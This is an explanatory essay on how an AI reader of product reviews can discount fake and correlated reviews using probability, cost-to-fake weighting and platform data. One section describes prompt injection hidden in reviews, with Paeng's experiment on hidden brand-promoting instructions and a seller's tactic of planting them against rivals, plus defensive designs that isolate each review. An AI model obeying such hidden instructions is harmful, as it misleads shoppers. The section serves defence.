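A reader rarely knows how many of a product's reviews are fake. If it thinks that 10% and 50% are equally likely, it should work out how probable the twelve reviews are at each rate, then add the two results for a good kettle and the two for a poor one. With 10% fakes, a good kettle has 9.8 chances in 10,000 of getting this exact run of reviews, and a poor one has 1.5. With 50% fakes, the figures are 3.9 and 10.9. The totals are 13.7 and 12.4, so the chance that the kettle is good is a little over 52%. Assuming the average rate of 30% would give 56%.

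This assumes that good and poor kettles have the same share of fake reviews, which Gandhi and colleagues' findings make doubtful. If 10% of a good kettle's reviews are fake and 50% of a poor one's are, the chance that this kettle is good falls to 47%. Complaints also lose some weight, even though nobody fakes them, because the fakes make complaints a smaller share of the poor kettle's reviews. Each complaint then multiplies the odds that the kettle is good by 0.6 instead of about 0.33.

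### When the seller picks the number of fakes

A seller can also look at his honest reviews and buy as many fakes as he needs. Suppose a poor kettle has five honest reviews, two positive and three negative. At face value, they give a 13% chance that it is good. The seller adds seven positive fakes, at about $20 each, and now has nine positive and three negative reviews, which at face value give a 95% chance. When sellers can do this, the number of positive reviews mostly reflects how much they were willing to spend.

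The seller can't easily delete the three complaints, so the reader can compare them with sales. If the kettle has had 100 orders and one buyer in twenty writes a review, it should have about five honest reviews. On average, one of those would be a complaint if the kettle is good, and three would be if it is poor. If complaints arrive independently, the chance of exactly three is 6.1% for a good kettle and 22.4% for a poor one. If the kettle was equally likely to be good or poor before the reader saw the complaints, the chance that it is good is now 6.1 / (6.1 + 22.4), or 21%.

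The seller can also dilute complaints by buying fake orders. Another 100 orders would raise the estimate to 67%, but at $20 each they would cost him $2,000, compared with $140 for the seven fake reviews. Complaints per order are therefore much harder to manipulate than the count of positive reviews. However, unhappy customers may be more likely to post, and a reader would have to learn the usual complaint rate for each kind of product.

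### How many reviews 200 reviews are worth

Multiplying the odds once for each review also assumes that reviewers make up their minds independently. Recruits who follow one seller's instructions don't, and honest customers may copy earlier reviews or an AI summary.

Suppose each rating equals the kettle's true quality plus an error with variance v. The average of n independent ratings has variance v/n. If the errors in any two ratings have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Those n ratings are therefore as informative as this many independent ones:

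effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 200 reviews and r = 0.1, the effective number is 200 / 20.9, or about 10. It cannot exceed 1/r, so even 100,000 such reviews would count as no more than 10. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler's work on combining dependent opinions. Panels of AI judges have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.206 counted as only 3.5 independent ones.

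A reader that ignores overlap in the evidence behind reviews becomes far too confident. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had language-model agents write reports on made-up documents, then combined the reports as if they were independent. The estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence.

Bara proves that it's generally impossible to tell from reports alone whether they share a source, since independent witnesses may write nearly the same thing and one source can produce very different texts. In one of his experiments, a program grouped similar reports to estimate how many sources there were. Changing how the reports presented the evidence shifted its estimate by 1.4 groups, while quadrupling the number of real sources barely changed it. A seller with a chatbot can vary the wording of fake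 reviews as much as he likes, so an AI reader should group reviews by account, purchase and date rather than by wording.

Suppose six of the kettle's nine positive reviews come from accounts that have all reviewed the same phone case and the same lamp. Treating the six as one review leaves four positive and three negative, which gives a 37% chance that the kettle is good. But if the link is a coincidence, this discards honest opinions. The effective-number formula can give a count between one and six. With r = 0.5, the six count as 1.7 reviews and the chance is 49%. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) uses a discount of this kind for sources with a shared origin.

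The formula is exact when errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and correlations, but only approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 1.70, compared with 1.88 by the formula, and at 0.6 they are worth 1.27, compared with 1.36. Counting linked accounts once is therefore a good rule when their reviews are close to copies, but it gives them too little weight when the link is weak.

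### Doing the arithmetic outside the model

Language models don't reliably make these adjustments themselves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts from invented sources. The models generally favored claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

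Telling a model to count each source once can improve or worsen its answers. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four recent models, using cases where they could calculate the right answer. When reports from one source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly and their answers got worse, because those reports deserved full weight. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers also got worse when the reports were independent, but they improved when the reports were copies.

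An AI reader can also recognise that two sources are linked and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 recognised in ten out of ten calls that two reports came from the same medical trial. In five separate calls, it counted the second report as independent support every time. In one version of the test, stating the relation explicitly fixed the error for GPT-5.5 but not for Alibaba's Qwen. These are small numbers of calls, but an AI reader of reviews needs to avoid the same error.

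Wu suggests having a model read each source separately and return what the source claims, how reliable it is and why, and where it came from. Ordinary software then combines these records by a fixed rule, which can also return no answer. Wu derived the best version of this rule, but his own system instead uses weights he set by hand.

His rule would need changing for reviews because it treats silence as evidence against a claim. In his example, a claim made by two out of three sources has a 39% chance of being true, but the chance falls to 0.1% if three more sources don't mention it. A seller could therefore discredit two honest complaints about a kettle's jamming lid by posting three fake reviews that never mention the lid. An AI reader should count silence only from reviewers who would be expensive for the seller to fake.

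### Weighing a review by what it would cost to fake

The table for the twelve reviews gives a weight for each share of fakes, and that share should be lower where reviews cost more to fake. An AI reader could therefore group reviews by how much they would cost to fake and estimate the share of fakes in each group. Suppose three of the kettle's nine positive reviews come from long-standing accounts with confirmed orders, where 10% of reviews are fake, and the other six come from new accounts with no purchase, where 75% are fake. If the three complaints are honest, the chance that the kettle is good is 29%. If all nine positive reviews belonged to the first group, it would be 87%.

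An AI reader should give little weight to how well a review is written. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) describes a system that gives more weight to clearer, better-argued reviews, but it works on academic peer reviews, where nobody is paying for praise. In *SUMFORU*, Feng and Jiang (2025) built a summarizer for Amazon products that drops reviews of fewer than five words and positive reviews with no helpful votes. Those filters remove uninformative comments, but people recruited to write fake reviews already write long ones, and a seller with many accounts could probably add the votes. Feng and Jiang evaluated how well the summaries suited each shopper and reflected the reviews.

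How a system combines trust with other factors also matters. Suppose a search assistant scores each review as 0.8 × relevance + 0.2 × trust. A perfectly relevant review from a source with no trust scores 0.80 and outranks a fully trusted review with a relevance of 0.7, which scores 0.76. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports a real case in software that stores memories for AI agents, where the trust term was too small to have any effect. Multiplying avoids the problem because a trust score of zero rules a review out. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied relevance by a reliability score for each type of source. On 120 health documents, the share of good results among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the weak sources in that test had labels that revealed they were weak.

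A fake review can contain false claims about its origin, so an AI reader has to get its information about a review from the platform's records and ignore any such claims in the text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a claimed source changes how much weight models give a statement even when nothing confirms the claim. A line such as "verified buyer, third purchase" in the text should not add weight to the review.

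### Evidence the seller can't write

Return rates are harder for a seller to influence than reviews. Suppose buyers return 3% of good kettles and 12% of poor ones. If four out of 50 orders come back, the odds that the kettle is good fall by about two-thirds, lowering an 87% chance to 70%. A seller can improve this record with fake orders that nobody returns, but each one multiplies the odds by only 1.10. The seller would need about seven, or $140 worth, to double the odds, while a single positive review doubles them if the reader takes it at face value.

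Independent tests can carry even more weight. If a laboratory correctly approves 90% of good kettles and wrongly approves 10% of poor ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a kettle is good by nine. This would raise the kettle with a 26% chance of being good to 76%. The reader should look for the result on the laboratory's own site, since the articles about the Apollo-9 wristband included invented expert reviews. Tests are also useful because, as Cherep and colleagues note, customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality, even when nobody has faked them.

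Repeat purchases are useful evidence for coffee or printer paper, but less so for kettles. A shopping agent could also keep its own record of how earlier purchases turned out. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) simulates an agent that compares a shopping platform's claims about a product with the user's verdict after buying it, then updates a record of how reliable that platform is. A seller can't edit such a record, but one household buys too few things to learn much about most sellers.

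When a product has no test results or public return rates, as many don't, the agent should tell the user how much its recommendation depends on reviews it can't verify. If only three of the nine positive reviews and all three complaints come from confirmed, unconnected buyers, it could report both that the kettle has a 95% chance of being good if every review is honest and that the chance is 23% based on the confirmed reviews alone. Designers probably have to require this disclosure explicitly, because most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested usually picked an answer when they could have said that the question had none.

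### Instructions hidden in a review

Besides giving false evidence, a fake review can also be written to take control of the system that reads it. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate the two. If a summarizer is given a kettle's reviews and asked to list its good and bad points, one review might contain an instruction to ignore the request and recommend another kettle. Security researchers call this prompt injection. On a web page, the instruction can be tiny or white on white so that shoppers don't see it.

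*The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) cites a February 2026 report in which Microsoft found 31 companies trying to bias AI assistants' recommendations with instructions hidden in links.

Paeng also tested hidden instructions. He gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds, four of them about the brand Edifier, and hid an instruction promoting Edifier in one of the four. GPT-4o mini then put Edifier in its top two 40% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 8% of the time, down from 54%, and never in 50 trials when Paeng also made the document longer and more persuasive. When he instead replaced the document with a review of another brand, Claude put Edifier in its top two 28% of the time, so the hidden instruction hurt Edifier more than losing the document did.

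A seller could hurt a rival by planting a clumsy instruction that praises the rival's product. The shopper probably wouldn't notice, because the models never refused to answer and just ranked other brands higher. The experiment used at most 100 trials per condition, and newer Claude models may behave differently.

### Reading each review alone

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a safer design for a system that summarizes reviews:

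1. The designers, or the user, choose a fixed list of categories, such as "easy to use" or "good price".
2. A model reads one review, without seeing any others, and can return only its verdicts in those categories. It can't search, buy or pass on free text.
3. The system repeats this for every review.
4. A separate step combines the verdicts and ranks the products.

If an AI reader judges each review separately, an instruction hidden in one review can change only that review's verdicts, which its author could have done with an ordinary fake review. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposed a similar approach for web search, in which a model answers from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers, so that a few corrupted passages can affect only a few answers.

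Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built a shopping agent in which one model scores each review from 0 to 10, in whole numbers, on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The model that does the shopping sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews. They tested it on 500 shopping requests, with an instruction in one review meant to stop the agent from buying the right product. The success rate of these attacks fell to zero. Even without an attack, though, the unprotected agent fully met only 21.8% of requests. GPT-4o wrote all of the reviews in the test.

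Jacob and colleagues exclude reviews that are merely false from the attacks they consider. If seven of the kettle's twelve reviews are fakes that score 10 for support, the median is 10, whatever the five real customers wrote. A median also hides rare but serious complaints, such as one customer's report of an electric shock. A separate yes-or-no field for safety faults would catch that report, but rivals could fake safety reports too.

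*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes another system, one for choosing between conflicting sources. It gets a separate answer from each document, finds the answers that contradict each other, and looks for a large set that agree, favouring documents that rank higher. This makes sense for factual questions, but with reviews the largest consistent set could be the fakes, because a seller's fakes all agree while honest customers often disagree about the same kettle.

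A model that reads reviews separately also can't detect that thirty of them praise the spout in the same week. Other software has to compare the accounts and dates and give the model the results as numbers.

### Which parts have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested parts of this method, mostly outside shopping. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes tests on panels of AI models with increasing numbers of unreliable members. Majority voting deteriorated quickly, while weighting members by how well they answered questions with known answers held up better. A review site could score its reviewers the same way on products that laboratories have tested, but most customers review too few products for this to work well, which is also a problem for the influence limiter.

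Evidence from recommendations is more limited. Luo and Chen tried reordering web pages, a crude way of weighing them by how hard they are to fake, and this removed only about a sixth of the fake recommendations.

None of these studies tests the full method on product reviews that include known fakes. The weights in the kettle example also depend on invented shares of fakes, and a real system would have to estimate those shares for each kind of account and site.

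Researchers could test ways of weighting reviews using the roughly 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook, along with similar products whose sellers didn't. Each version of the AI reader would see only the reviews posted by the end of a campaign, then predict the ratings honest customers gave several months later. One version would use the plain average, one would judge the wording, one would weight reviews by the cost of faking them, and a fourth would do the same but also discount linked accounts. If the last two didn't predict better than the plain average, they wouldn't be worth the extra work.

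### New sellers with few reviews

One objection is that these rules disadvantage new and small sellers, even honest ones. If a new kettle has three positive reviews from a group in which 10% are fake, it has an 85% chance of being good. If the same three reviews come from customers with new accounts and no confirmed order, and 75% of such reviews are fake, the chance is only 58%.

Newcomers already do badly with AI agents that count reviews. For one of the models that Allouah and colleagues tested, ten times as many reviews roughly tripled a product's odds of selection. The effective-number formula would narrow that gap, because with r = 0.1, 20 reviews count as 6.9 and 2,000 as just under 10. Newcomers would still need a way to get their first credible reviews, such as Amazon's Vine programme. An agent could also sometimes recommend a promising new product when returns are free, and tell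 the shopper that the evidence is thin.

### Sellers who learn the rules

Sellers will study whatever rules an AI reader uses, and they gain more by beating those rules than by fooling one shopper, because the same agent may advise millions. A rule that favours long, specific reviews will stop working once sellers learn it. A rule based on how much a review costs to fake should hold up better, because sellers who know it still have to pay for the accounts and orders. Account age is a weaker sign of cost, since fraudsters can create accounts and wait.

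Giving complaints full weight gives rivals a reason to plant fake ones. When half of a product's reviews are fake, one complaint cancels out more than four positive reviews. Planting a complaint on Amazon costs a rival about $27, which may seem cheap if agents respond strongly to it. The reader therefore has to check the accounts behind complaints as carefully as those behind praise, and count a burst of complaints from linked accounts as one or two.

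### Who holds the evidence

Platforms hold most of the data these rules need, and this is the most serious practical obstacle. An outside agent can see a review's date, its verified-purchase mark and perhaps the reviewer's other reviews, but usually only the platform can see returns, order totals and sign-in records. The results of Overgoor and colleagues suggest that outsiders could do a good deal with what they can see if they had access to enough reviews.

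A platform could share what an AI reader needs without revealing who its customers are. Each review could include confirmation of the order, a rough account age and a group number shared with reviews from linked accounts. Each product could list its number of orders and returns. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) proposes something similar for AI systems in general, with labels that group records by source before the model reads them. Bara points out that such labels show which reports share a source but not how much weight to give them, so the platform would also have to estimate r, perhaps from the campaigns it has already caught.

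Publishing group numbers would show fraudsters which of their accounts the platform has connected. A platform could avoid this by publishing only a total for each product, for example that a kettle's 200 reviews are worth about ten independent ones. Shoppers and outside agents would then have to trust that total, and a platform that earns commission on the kettle has some reason to overstate it. An auditor with access to the underlying records could check a sample of these totals. Without data or an audit, an outside agent should assume a high share of fakes, give praise little weight and tell the shopper that it is doing so.
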